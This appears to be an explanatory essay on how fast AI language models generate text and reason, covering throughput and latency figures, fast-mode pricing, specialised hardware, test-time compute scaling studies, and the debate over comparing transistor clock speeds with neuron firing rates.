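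The throughput forecast is harder to score because the developers of the leading closed models don't publish how much training data they use. By the same arithmetic as for GPT-3, 1.8 million years of work corresponds to training on about 160 trillion tokens.

Fast writing doesn't guarantee an early finish. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting takes 44 minutes per task on average, while GPT-6 Astra at its own highest setting takes 19, although it writes less than half as fast by one reading. GPT-6 Astra wrote 54 million tokens over the whole set of tests and Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million. (Fable 5.2 also scored higher, 65 against 57.)

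### Small models and fast ones

Smaller models are available at much higher speeds. Google's mid-tier Gemini 3.5 Flash writes 204 tokens a second, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, nearly twice as many as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* ranked 87 models in June 2026. The open model gpt-oss-120b reached 358 tokens a second, and the diffusion model Mercury 2 came first with 1,075, though other measurements put Mercury 2 nearer 600. At 1,075 tokens a second, it runs 129 times as fast as human thought, just above the 125 times that Steinhardt expected only for owners willing to pay extra. But it reaches that speed by writing many tokens per pass, and it isn't among the most capable models.

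Model size alone doesn't explain the differences in speed. In the same ranking, gpt-oss-20b, a sixth the size of gpt-oss-120b, wrote only 268 tokens a second. *Quick LLM API pricing comparison*, by the blogger jezzarax, lists it at 1,000 on Groq's specialised chips. Speed therefore depends on the model, the chip and how they are run, so quoting the fastest model's speed alongside the best model's abilities describes a system that nobody sells.

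### What a faster answer costs

Customers can also pay to have the same model run faster. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2, which writes up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price per token. That would raise its measured speed of 103 tokens a second to as much as about 258, or 31 times the speed of human thought, which is above the top of Steinhardt's range. The price rises from $8 to $16 per million tokens read and from $40 to $80 per million written. Mowshowitz (2026) called this "a remarkably good deal" in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Claude Opus 5 has a fast mode with the same multiple, which would take it from 53 tokens a second to about 132.

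Fable 5.2's fast mode costs twice as much per token but up to five times as much per hour, because the model also produces more tokens in that time. Writing continuously, it produces about 370,000 tokens an hour at ordinary speed, which cost about $15, and up to 930,000 in fast mode, which cost $74.

The price of a service depends on what customers will pay as well as what it costs to run. The best public evidence on cost comes from InferenceX, a set of tests in which the research firm SemiAnalysis runs open models on many kinds of chips. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) gives figures for one configuration. A chip processes about 5,900 tokens a second in total when each user receives about 25 tokens a second, but only about 200 when each user receives 260.

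A tenfold gain in speed thus cuts the chip's output about thirtyfold. Under Steinhardt's rule, speed grows with the square of the factor by which throughput falls, so the same gain should have cut output only by a factor of about 3.2. This result supports Ege Erdil's view that delays Steinhardt left out make high speeds expensive, but one configuration can't refute the rule, since a different arrangement of chips might do better. The result may also explain why fast modes stop at two or three times the ordinary speed.

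The thirtyfold loss in throughput explains much about how companies price tokens. A chip costs its owner about the same per hour whether it serves a full batch or one customer who wants a fast response. It processes about 21 million tokens an hour with a full batch, at 5,900 a second, but only 720,000 with the single customer, at 200 a second. The chip's cost per token is therefore about thirty times higher for the single customer.

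### Why bandwidth isn't enough

If reading the weights were the only limit, a server's memory bandwidth would set its top speed. Shan and colleagues calculate this speed for GLM-5, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together can read 64 terabytes a second. With each weight stored in 4 bits, GLM-5 needs about 21 gigabytes of weights per token. Dividing the bandwidth by the gigabytes per token gives a limit of 3,047 tokens a second for a single user, even without a small model drafting text in advance.

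Real systems run far below this theoretical limit. The fastest result with conventional software was 256 tokens a second, for prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. That is 3.9 milliseconds per token, almost twelve times the theoretical minimum of a third of a millisecond.

Delays account for the difference. Conventional software runs a language model as thousands of small programs called kernels, one after another. Each kernel takes time to start and shut down. It also writes its intermediate results to the chip's main memory, and the next kernel has to fetch them. In a large batch these delays are small compared with the time spent on useful work, but with one user they take up most of the time.

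The wait for main memory adds to these delays. Like Chips and Cheese, Shan and colleagues find that this wait "has not improved at all", while bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation. New chips therefore speed up the reading of weights, which already takes little time. If each token takes 3.9 milliseconds and reading weights takes only a third of a millisecond, doubling the bandwidth saves less than a fifth of a millisecond.

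Software can remove some of the other delays. TileRT, a system from the developers of the programming language TileLang, runs the whole writing process as a single program that the server starts once and keeps on the chips. Some groups of threads load data while others calculate and others pass results between chips, whereas conventional software does these things in turn. TileRT keeps intermediate results in fast memory on the chip. It also gives whole chips different jobs. In one part of GLM-5.1, a later version of the model, one chip selects the earlier tokens that matter while the other seven do the main calculation.

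On an eight-chip B200 server, TileRT generated 494 tokens a second. The best conventional system reached 256, with half as much data to read because TileRT stored each weight in 8 bits. The best conventional result with 8-bit weights was 136. Reading 42 gigabytes per token limits the server to about 1,500 tokens a second, so TileRT reached roughly a third of that limit.

With prompts of 8,000 tokens, TileRT slowed to 340 tokens a second. The best conventional system reached 181 on a machine that links 72 newer chips, so the extra chips didn't much increase the speed for any one user.

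TileRT is fast, but each server works on only one request at a time. At the 8,000-token setting, it processed 160 tokens a second per chip, counting both prompt and answer. A conventional system handling twelve requests at once processed 240 per chip and gave each user 154 tokens a second. TileRT therefore produced text 2.2 times as fast for each user but processed a third fewer tokens per chip. Steinhardt's exchange predicts almost exactly that loss, though the agreement may be luck because the two systems used different chips and number formats. Shan and colleagues estimate that TileRT runs up to twice as fast as conventional software at the same cost per token.

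Engineers also have to fit the program to each model by hand, and a change in the model's design can undo much of the work. In August 2026 TileRT supported only a few models, and GLM-5.1 was already a generation old. AI coding agents speed up the routine tuning, but Shan and colleagues say new kinds of optimisation still need expert judgment.

### Chips designed for speed

Several companies have built the same ideas into hardware. Groq's chips follow a schedule that software sets in advance, which avoids the delay of scheduling operations as they run, and they keep data in fast on-chip memory. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. Its CS-3 has about 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, which it can read at 21 petabytes a second, about 330 times the bandwidth of the eight-chip B200 server.

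This design's weakness is its limited memory capacity. At 4 bits each, the 744 billion weights of GLM-5 take up about 372 gigabytes, so storing the weights alone would require nine such wafers. A model with 70 billion weights needs only 35 gigabytes and fits on one. Shan and colleagues write that no eight-GPU server can match the speed at which Cerebras runs a model of that size that uses all its weights for every token. Better scheduling can't close this gap, because software can bring a GPU closer to its bandwidth limit but can't raise the limit.

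Buyers of specialised chips also have to guess how many customers will pay for speed. A company with ordinary GPUs can move them within hours between reading prompts, serving large batches and serving a few fast users. Dedicated chips fix the share of fast capacity at purchase, and changing it takes months of moving racks and cables. A company that guesses wrong either leaves expensive machines idle or turns away its best-paying customers. Xiaomi and Z.ai both chose the flexible option, running the fast versions of their models on GPUs with TileRT. OpenAI was evaluating both Cerebras machines and the Groq chips that Nvidia now sells.

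### Who needs the speed

Companies had little reason to sell speed while people read everything the models wrote. A service that delivers 25 tokens a second writes almost five times as fast as the average person reads non-fiction. Readers would hardly notice if it ran ten times faster, but they would notice a thirtyfold increase in price. Providers therefore filled their batches and competed on price and quality. Steinhardt expected speeds to settle around five times that of human thought, based on the same observation about readers.

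Two uses have weakened that reasoning. The first is AI agents, which work through long tasks by writing commands, running programs and reading the results. Nobody reads most of what an agent writes, and each step has to wait for the one before, so any gain in writing speed finishes the task sooner. Shan and colleagues count agents as a growing part of the demand for very fast service.

Agents speed up by less than their models do, because they also wait for other things. An agent that spends half its time waiting for programs to run finishes only 1.4 times as fast when its model writes 2.5 times as fast. Agents also read far more than they write. In Artificial Analysis' tests, which include many agent tasks, Fable 5.2 took in about a hundred tokens for every one it produced. TileRT lost almost a third of its speed when prompts grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the median prompt is 140,000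 tokens in a test SemiAnalysis built from records of real programming sessions. SemiAnalysis had not yet run TileRT on that test in August 2026, but TileRT's 494 tokens a second is probably well above what a programming agent would get.

The other use for faster models is voice conversation, where people notice even a short silence. OpenAI's GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time. Ordinary speech needs only about 3.6 tokens a second, which GPT-4 could produce in 2023. But if a model needs 500 tokens of thought before answering, the listener waits almost five seconds at 103 tokens a second and about one second at 494.

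## Does thinking longer make models better, and must the thinking be done in sequence?

The 500 tokens that delay a spoken reply are reasoning, text that the model writes first and then uses to answer. Leading models now write thousands of these tokens for a hard question, and sometimes more than a hundred thousand. Without this reasoning, the models would answer much sooner but usually worse, partly because a transformer can do so few steps in sequence before it has to produce a token.

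### What one forward pass can't do

A large transformer runs every token through the same 80 to 100 layers, whether the question is easy or hard. This is a short sequence, about as long as the hundred steps that connectionists thought the brain had time for when naming a picture.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) showed how such a short chain limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. They proved that a circuit of simple gates can reproduce any such computation. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. A longer input needs more gates, but the circuit's depth (the longest path from an input to the output) stays the same. Computer scientists call the class of problems such circuits can solve TC⁰.

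Solving a system of linear equations almost certainly lies outside TC⁰, and so does checking whether a set of if-then rules contradicts itself. Both claims rest on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

The proof also assumes that the number of bits in each value inside the model grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Real models are even more restricted, using 16 or 32 bits however long the text is. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that the limit results from designing models to train in parallel, and that any design as parallel as the transformer would probably have similar limits.

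Because the proof concerns exact answers to inputs of unlimited length, it doesn't rule out success on shorter ones. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how long an input a model with a given number of layers can handle. Their results cover the five-cups puzzle, which a model can solve by combining the swaps in pairs. In their construction, 32 layers are enough for 107 swaps and 80 layers for about 440,000. Each doubling of the list requires four more layers, so a thousand swaps need about 45. For deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers about 2.1 billion.

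In theory, the limit hardly matters in a large model for problems of this kind. The calculation shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In experiments on tracking tasks like the cups, though, the depth that models needed to learn the task closely matched the theory. Problems that don't break into pairs as easily are harder and require a longer chain.

### Depth from written steps

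A model can perform more computing steps in sequence by writing down intermediate results, a practice known as chain of thought, because each pass through the model builds on the tokens from earlier passes. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 80,000 layers in sequence.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much this adds depends on how many tokens the model writes relative to the length of the input. In the table, *n* is the number of input tokens.

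| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Cannot follow the cups through a list of any length |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best | Still cannot tell whether one-way streets lead from A to B |
| About *n* | Any task that requires tracking a fixed set of states | Can follow the cups |
| About *n*² | Some harder problems too | Can tell whether one-way streets lead from A to B |
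| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P | Can solve systems of linear equations |

The "cannot" entries depend on conjectures like the one about TC⁰ and P. The "can" entries assume a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention divides its weight evenly among the selected tokens and each part of a layer can normalise a selected subset of its inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running as many passes as the last row might require would probably be impractical for a large model.

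Writing more tokens is an inefficient way to gain depth. Adding a number of layers proportional to log *n* is enough for the street problem, but adding log *n* tokens is not, because an extra layer updates every position in the text while an extra token adds only one. Some designers therefore run the same block of layers several times before each token, which adds depth without adding text. The company Thinking Machines released a looped model of this kind, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026. It scored 20 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, so as far as outsiders can tell, looping still contributes little to the performance of the leading models.

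### From o1 to the effort setting

In 2022 researchers reported that language models solved more problems when they wrote out their steps. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained to do this well. Through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, o1 learned to break down hard steps, catch its own mistakes and switch approaches when one failed. Its accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation it used while answering (test-time compute), so each further gain of the same size required multiplying that computation.

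With a single attempt at each problem, OpenAI's o1 solved 74 per cent of the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students. The earlier GPT-4o solved between 9 and 12 per cent, depending on which of the company's figures one uses. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts raised the lower figure to only 13 per cent. One long chain of reasoning was therefore much more accurate than a vote among 64 short answers, though o1's extra training must account for part of the difference.

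The web page *o1* (2024) quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said on the day of the release that o1 "thinks for seconds" and that the company aimed for hours, days or even weeks. Other developers soon followed. DeepSeek's R1, an open model released in January 2025, solved 80 per cent of the same exam.

By 2026 reasoning had become a standard feature that developers could adjust. According to Anthropic, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.1, and developers choose its depth through an "effort" setting. A single response can run to 128,000 tokens. Digital Applied (2026) reports that an earlier version, Fable 5, solved about 11.5 per cent of a set of hard programming problems at low effort and 30.9 per cent at the maximum. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5 or 6 per cent at every setting. Its flat results are a mild version of the problem with Vinge's speeded-up dog, which is that more time helps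 only a mind that can use it.

### Many attempts and a checker

One way to use more test-time compute is to generate a longer chain, which researchers call sequential scaling and which relies on a system's serial speed. In parallel scaling, which relies on throughput, the model makes many independent attempts and a vote or a checker picks one. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) measures both methods by total tokens, which determine the cost, and by the tokens in the longest chain, which determine the wait. Eight chains of 50,000 tokens cost as much as one chain of 400,000, but if each chain runs at 100 tokens a second, the eight finish together in about 8 minutes, while the single chain takes 67.

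If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 250 attempts. The chance drops to 22 per cent if the model solves the problem once in a thousand tries.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much repeated attempts help by having an open DeepSeek model try to repair 300 real faults in published software, with each project's own tests as the checker. The model repaired 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43 per cent. With five attempts, the DeepSeek model repaired more faults than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, at less than a third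 of the cost.

These results depend on having a test that recognises a correct repair. Brown and colleagues also gave a small Llama model mathematics problems and checked whether any of its attempts contained the right answer. At least one did for 82.9 per cent of problems with 100 attempts, and for 98.4 per cent with 10,000. But the correct answers were often too rare to win a vote, and when a vote or a scoring model had to choose the answer, the same increase in attempts raised the best success rate only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

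OpenAI ran into the same obstacle in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. A version of o1 wrote many candidate programs and could submit 50 per problem. It scored 213 points when software chose which programs to submit, compared with 156 when they were chosen at random. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

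Even with a perfect checker, repeated attempts become less efficient. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that once these attempts have solved the easy problems, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation to solve. It concludes that further progress requires more work on individual answers.

### Making one chain longer

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to do that. They chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions, collected a Google model's reasoning for each, and trained an open model with 32 billion weights on the questions and reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

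To control the length of the reasoning, when the model tried to finish, their program replaced the marker that ends the thinking with the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer. After "Wait", it rechecked the letters and found the third.

On the 30 AIME problems of 2024, the intervention raised the score from 50 to 57 per cent. That is two more problems, so the gain deserves little weight. The relationship between accuracy and reasoning length is more informative. Accuracy rose as the model was allowed to reason for longer, then levelled off by the time the program had added "Wait" six times, and too many repetitions could send the model into loops.

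Muennighoff and colleagues also found that the original model, before training on the 1,000 questions, couldn't match the trained model by voting over as many as 64 attempts. They took this as support for sequential scaling. But they compared a model with special training to one without it, as in the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o.

### Which works better for the same budget?

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by using one base model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, and sorting competition problems by how often the model solved them. On easier problems, repeatedly revising an answer tended to beat making independent attempts, because the first answer was usually on the right track. Independent attempts worked better on harder problems because they could explore different approaches. Choosing the method according to difficulty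 performed as well as picking the best of many independent answers, with about a quarter of the computation.

On questions where a smaller model already had some success, extra test-time compute could help it outperform a model about 14 times larger. On the hardest questions it helped very little, and a larger model was a better use of compute.

A later comparison favours parallel attempts more clearly. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, asked models from three families to answer a question, look at the answer and answer again, for up to eight rounds. Independent answers did better on both competition mathematics and programming. Giving the sequential answers the same vote or checker didn't close the gap. Longer input wasn't the cause either, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left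 accuracy at about 62 or 63 per cent.

The remaining explanation was that models stop exploring once they have seen their own answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote far less reasoning in later rounds, in some cases fewer than 2,000 tokens on average. In one chain where the correct answer was 735, a Qwen model gave 147 as its seventh answer and repeated both the argument and the number in its eighth.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five inexpensive models on 350 tasks and counted every call against the budget. In mathematics, writing three answers and picking one raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on average. Two models that criticised and revised a single answer gained less than one point, which could be chance. In programming, keeping whichever of two programs passed more of the public examples added 6.2 points. Asking the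 model itself to choose among three programs lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, mostly because it often failed to return a usable choice.

A stronger model was also better value than extra computation on a cheaper one. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of 60 mathematics problems with a single attempt each, at 10 cents a problem. The best of the cheaper models solved 52 with extra attempts, at 18 cents a problem.

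For generating and editing images, however, *UniT* (2026) finds that sequential scaling, which refines one image step by step, works better than choosing among independent images. It recommends parallel attempts when speed matters more than quality. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open models, generating more than 30 billion tokens, and found that no single method was always best.

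Much of the disagreement probably arises because "sequential" covers different kinds of extra thinking. In o1, the model continues a line of thought that it hasn't finished. In Gu and Yang's experiments, the model has already settled on an answer and is asked to look again. The first kind seems much more useful than the second. "Wait" falls between the two, and its modest effect is consistent with this, but none of these studies tested the explanation directly.

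Parallel attempts suit the hardware better than one long chain. A chip can process 250 attempts at a problem as a batch, while a single chain of the same total length needs 250 times as many passes. Developers therefore have a reason to use many attempts even where one long chain would work somewhat better.

### Problems that can't be divided

Parallel attempts may not help at all with some problems. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that these include much of what people want from AI, and that progress on them requires more computation in sequence. In its Sudoku example, a solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on the others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. Extra solvers would therefore speed up a stack of easy puzzles but not a single hard one, even if both took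 the same total work.

Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a network of reasonable width can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. They call all other problems inherently serial. For an input of a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, and its square is 400. A parallel problem might therefore need a few hundred sequential steps, while a serial one might need a million.

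The standard example of a problem that seems to require sequential work is finding the final output of a diagram of logic gates with given inputs. The obvious method works through the gates in order, and nobody knows how to skip far ahead. Theorists have shown that a general shortcut for this problem would give a shortcut for every problem in P. Most therefore believe that no such shortcut exists, but they haven't proved it.

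Another example is Rule 110, a row of cells that changes step by step according to eight simple rules, each based only on a cell and its two neighbours. The system can simulate any computer, so predicting its thousandth row generally means working out the 999 before it. Liu and colleagues also include in this category the motion of many colliding bodies, decisions that depend on earlier decisions, and mathematical questions.

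They also cite experiments. When a network learned to control a simulated humanoid robot, doubling its layers from four to eight helped more than making it 16 times as wide. On four mathematics tests, one longer chain of reasoning beat a vote among shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. The mathematics result is some of the best evidence for sequential scaling, because the comparison used a fixed token budget and lengthened the reasoning itself instead of asking the model to review its answer.

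Their new theorem applies to diffusion models in which one round of refinement can solve only problems in TC⁰. Under certain conditions, even infinitely many rounds can't solve anything harder, because the rounds converge on an answer rather than building a long chain of sequential steps. Google DeepMind's mathematics score dropped after it converted Gemma 4 to diffusion, which is consistent with the theorem, but the drop could also have occurred because the conversion was done cheaply. A diffusion model that writes in blocks regains some sequential depth by feeding each finished block into the next.

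The hypothesis is stronger as theory than as a description of ordinary work. It concerns the worst cases of a problem, and Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may solve most of the cases people meet, or come close enough to be useful. Mathematics is their least convincing example. The school problems they start from, whose sums depend on one another, have only a handful of steps, so a theorem about problems that grow without limit does not apply to them. Finding a new proof is largely a search, which can be divided among many parallel attempts, and Liu and colleagues say that for problems harder than P the amount of computation matters more than its order.

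Yudkowsky's claim that people had to discover electricity before they could invent the transistor describes the same kind of dependence as the diagram of gates. Applying Amdahl's law requires knowing what fraction of research must happen in sequence, and neither the claim nor the theory gives that fraction.

### When more thinking makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. The researchers had to build tasks to produce this decline because standard arithmetic tests did not show it. Their results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often this happens in normal use.

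Among agents, which act as well as answer, it may be fairly common. Yang and colleagues had a DeepSeek model carry out 160 tasks in simulated apps. It completed 78 when it simply worked through them and 55 when it stopped to review its progress after every two steps. They also cite a study in which higher effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent program and test. (Since "equal" counts towards the 21, the figure shows wasted effort more than damage.)

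Even a developer's own settings can make a model think too long. Claude Fable 5.1 has five effort levels, and its best score in the Artificial Analysis ranking came from the second highest. These results are consistent with a general benefit from test-time compute. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best achievable result kept improving with more compute, as long as the method suited the model and the problem, which a fixed instruction to think longer doesn't ensure.

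### What the thinking costs in time

A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second makes its user wait 8 minutes and 20 seconds. A person thinking at the usual reference rate of 500 tokens a minute would need 100 minutes for the same text.

| Text | Tokens | At 100 tokens per second | At the human reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply without reasoning | 500 | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
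| s1's reasoning on an AIME problem, with the most "Waits" | 7,320 | 73 seconds | 15 minutes |
| A long chain of reasoning | 50,000 | 8 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5's output on an office task | 139,000 | 23 minutes | 4.6 hours |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which measured Fable 5 on the AA-Briefcase test. At 91 tokens a second, the model took about 25 minutes per task to write its output and 3 more to run its tools. Writing took nearly 90 per cent of the time, so a faster model would have finished this test sooner.

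The human column is calculated as if a person would have to think every one of those tokens, which is doubtful. The AIME's time limit provides a rough check. Contestants get three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, which is close to the 15 minutes in the table, so the reference rate seems reasonable for this exam. At 100 tokens a second, s1 would finish a problem about ten times as fast as a contestant who used all 12 minutes, though it got 13 of the 30 problems wrong.

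Models that reason at length have largely lost their speed advantage over earlier models. In mid-2023 GPT-4 wrote about 12 tokens a second, so it could deliver a 500-token reply in 42 seconds. A 2026 model that writes 100 tokens a second but first reasons for 50,000 tokens takes more than 8 minutes to deliver a reply of that length. That is twelve times as long, even though the model writes eight times as fast. To match GPT-4's 42 seconds, it would have to write about 1,200 tokens a second, more than ten times as fast as Fable 5.2.

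The forecasters who valued long sequential thought, including Muehlhauser and Salamon, were therefore right that it matters, since reasoning models get much of their ability from it. But forecasters mostly thought of speed as a way to save time, while developers have used much of it to improve answers.

A model can also save time by using fewer tokens. SemiAnalysis suggests that Anthropic's Mythos might have returned answers sooner than the company's Opus model, despite costing five times as much per token, because it solved the same problems with fewer tokens. Many of SemiAnalysis's own engineers had become willing to give up a little quality for speed. They had been paying six times the normal price to run an older Opus model 2.5 times as fast, and they were reluctant to switch when a slightly better version came out without a fast mode.

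## Was it a mistake to compare transistors with neurons?

Dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate gives a factor in the millions. The top-ranked model of late 2026 writes only about 12 times as fast as a person thinks, if human thought runs at the usual estimate of 8.3 tokens a second. In 2024, when most models were slower still, Ege Erdil argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that this comparison had always been misleading. Several readers defended parts of it in the long discussion that followed.

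Erdil starts with the clock tick, which lasts about 0.7 nanoseconds on an A100, too short for the chip to do anything that could be called thinking. Fetching a number takes about 30 ticks from the nearest cache (a small memory beside the arithmetic units) and 200 to 350 from the next cache out. Such waits add up over a whole forward pass, so Erdil arrives at 20 milliseconds (about 28 million ticks) per token, or 50 tokens a second.

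The same numbers show how far the clock ratio is from a speed-up factor. At 200 firings a second, a neuron can fire about 24 times while a person thinks one token. The A100's clock is seven million times as fast as that neuron. To think seven million times as fast as a person, the chip would have to write a whole token in 24 ticks, which is less time than it needs to fetch one number. In general,

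speed-up factor = (clock rate / firing rate) × (firings per human token / ticks per machine token)

At 28 million ticks per token, this gives 7,000,000 × 24 / 28,000,000, or 6. Anyone who takes the first fraction as the answer assumes that the second equals one.

### Efficient chips and fast chips

Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second, or 20 milliseconds per token, is for a chip whose owner wants to keep it busy. Jacob Steinhardt's estimate of 0.7 milliseconds per pass is about thirty times shorter because he spreads each multiplication over hundreds of A100s and leaves most of their arithmetic units idle.

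Erdil's figure is therefore a fair account of what made commercial sense, but not of what silicon allows. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip runs DeepSeek's R1 at over 700 tokens a second for a single user, without a small model drafting text in advance. Some of the delay also comes from outside the AI chip. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) examines models with 7 or 8 billion weights that serve one user on an H100. It finds that they run slower than memory bandwidth allows, and attributes the gap to the time the central processor takes to launch each small program.

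None of this rescues the clock ratio, since even Steinhardt's faster pass takes about a million ticks.

### Counting operations instead

Erdil proposed comparing total computation instead, using an estimate that a brain performs 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about as many as one H100 can. A forward pass of a leading model in 2024 probably took between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so a brain could do the equivalent of 1,000 to 10,000 passes a second. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

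The argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The same division implies that an H100 could write 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, but it reaches that rate only by serving many users at once. Erdil's point was that it writes a single text at about 50 tokens a second.

The figure of 10^15 is also shaky. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains that it is much easier to estimate how much the brain communicates than how much it computes. Nerve impulses seem to carry most long-distance messages, and researchers can quantify the information in them fairly easily, but what counts as an "operation" is much less clear. One reader of Erdil's essay multiplied 86 billion neurons by a thousand connections and a thousand signals a second, divided by ten because neurons are noisy and sometimes fail to fire, and got nearly 10^16. Kaj Sotala's 2012 collection of estimates of the computing power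 needed to match a brain ranges from 10^11 to 10^25.

Another reader objected to measuring brains in operations per second. A chip that performs a million operations a second takes in two million numbers and returns a million results in that time, which anyone can check from outside. For a brain, the figure describes what researchers suppose happens inside it, and a different program might produce the same thoughts with far less arithmetic. Erdil answered that GPT-4's computing needs matter today even if better software later cuts them to a tenth, and that the same holds for the brain. This is a reasonable defence of measuring the brain's computation, but it doesn't make the measurement more certain.

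### What the replies rescued

One reply to Erdil was that the interval between a neuron's firings, from 10 milliseconds to a second, doesn't correspond to a useful piece of thinking either. Erdil agreed, and said this was why nobody should use the metric. The two errors don't cancel out, because a person gets through a token in about 24 firing intervals, while the chip needs 28 million clock ticks.

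The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that many people held the view Erdil was attacking. Erdil had cited a debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the gap between processor and neuron speeds as a big reason why computers could beat brains. Byrnes thought that dividing one speed by the other was "not the right calculation", though not entirely irrelevant. He defended the weaker claim that there will sooner or later be AIs that think and act at least 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

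Byrnes was thinking of whole tasks, such as founding a company. His imagined AI would look up tax law, write a job advertisement, search for offices and redesign a product after early complaints. It would do each of these at least as well as a good human founder and 10 to 100 times as fast, except where it had to wait for other people. He expected this "someday", perhaps not for decades. Erdil found the claim too ill-defined to be true as stated. He thought something like it would come true, but because of throughput or better software, not low latency. By the end of their discussion, Byrnes wasn't sure that they disagreed about anything substantive.

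Their exchange shows why the clock ratio matters less than it seems. A factor of 10 to 100 is at least a hundred thousand times smaller than the ratio of ten million, so Byrnes could still be right even if nearly all of the hardware advantage were lost. But the claim is about finished work, so neither clock rates nor token rates can establish it.

When readers pointed out how fast language models produce text, Erdil mainly replied that speed falls as quality and breadth rise. A program that does one simple thing can do it very quickly, while a more general system takes longer over each step. If GPT-4 thinks faster than a person because it produces text sooner, then a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. One reader accepted this conclusion but suggested comparing two systems on the harder tasks among those that both can do. On that test, the calculator is faster than GPT-4 at arithmetic, but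 it can't write essays at any speed.

The repair seems sound, but the answer then depends on how hard the tasks are. 

Another defence of the comparison, from a reader, relied on power density. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the working layer is a millimetre thick. A brain gives off about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, a hundred thousand times less. Chip designers usually use a higher power density to run a faster clock, so the reader expected that the brain's computation could run many orders of magnitude faster if someone got it to work on silicon.

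Erdil's figures imply a smaller advantage. An H100 draws 700 watts to do roughly the arithmetic a brain is thought to do on 20 watts, so it uses 35 times as much energy per operation. With a hundred thousand times the power in the same volume, it could therefore do only about 3,000 times as many operations per second. It can reach that rate only if the data it needs is stored nearby. A brain stores the strength of each connection at the connection itself, while a GPU keeps its weights in separate memory and is slowed by having to fetch them.

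### Ten thousand times faster

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares revived the comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even unusually fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. One billion switches a second is ten million times that rate. They argued that transistors would keep a 10,000-fold lead even if matching a single spike required a thousand operations.

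Critics called this an egregious error, partly because they took the thousand operations to be the total work. A neuron has about a thousand incoming connections, and even one multiplication occupies thousands of transistors, so the total could be far higher. The book's online notes, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, specify that the thousand operations happen in series, with any number of transistors working in parallel at each step. On that reading, more work per spike requires a bigger machine but not necessarily a slower one. One critic who had called the claim utterly false withdrew the objection during the discussion.

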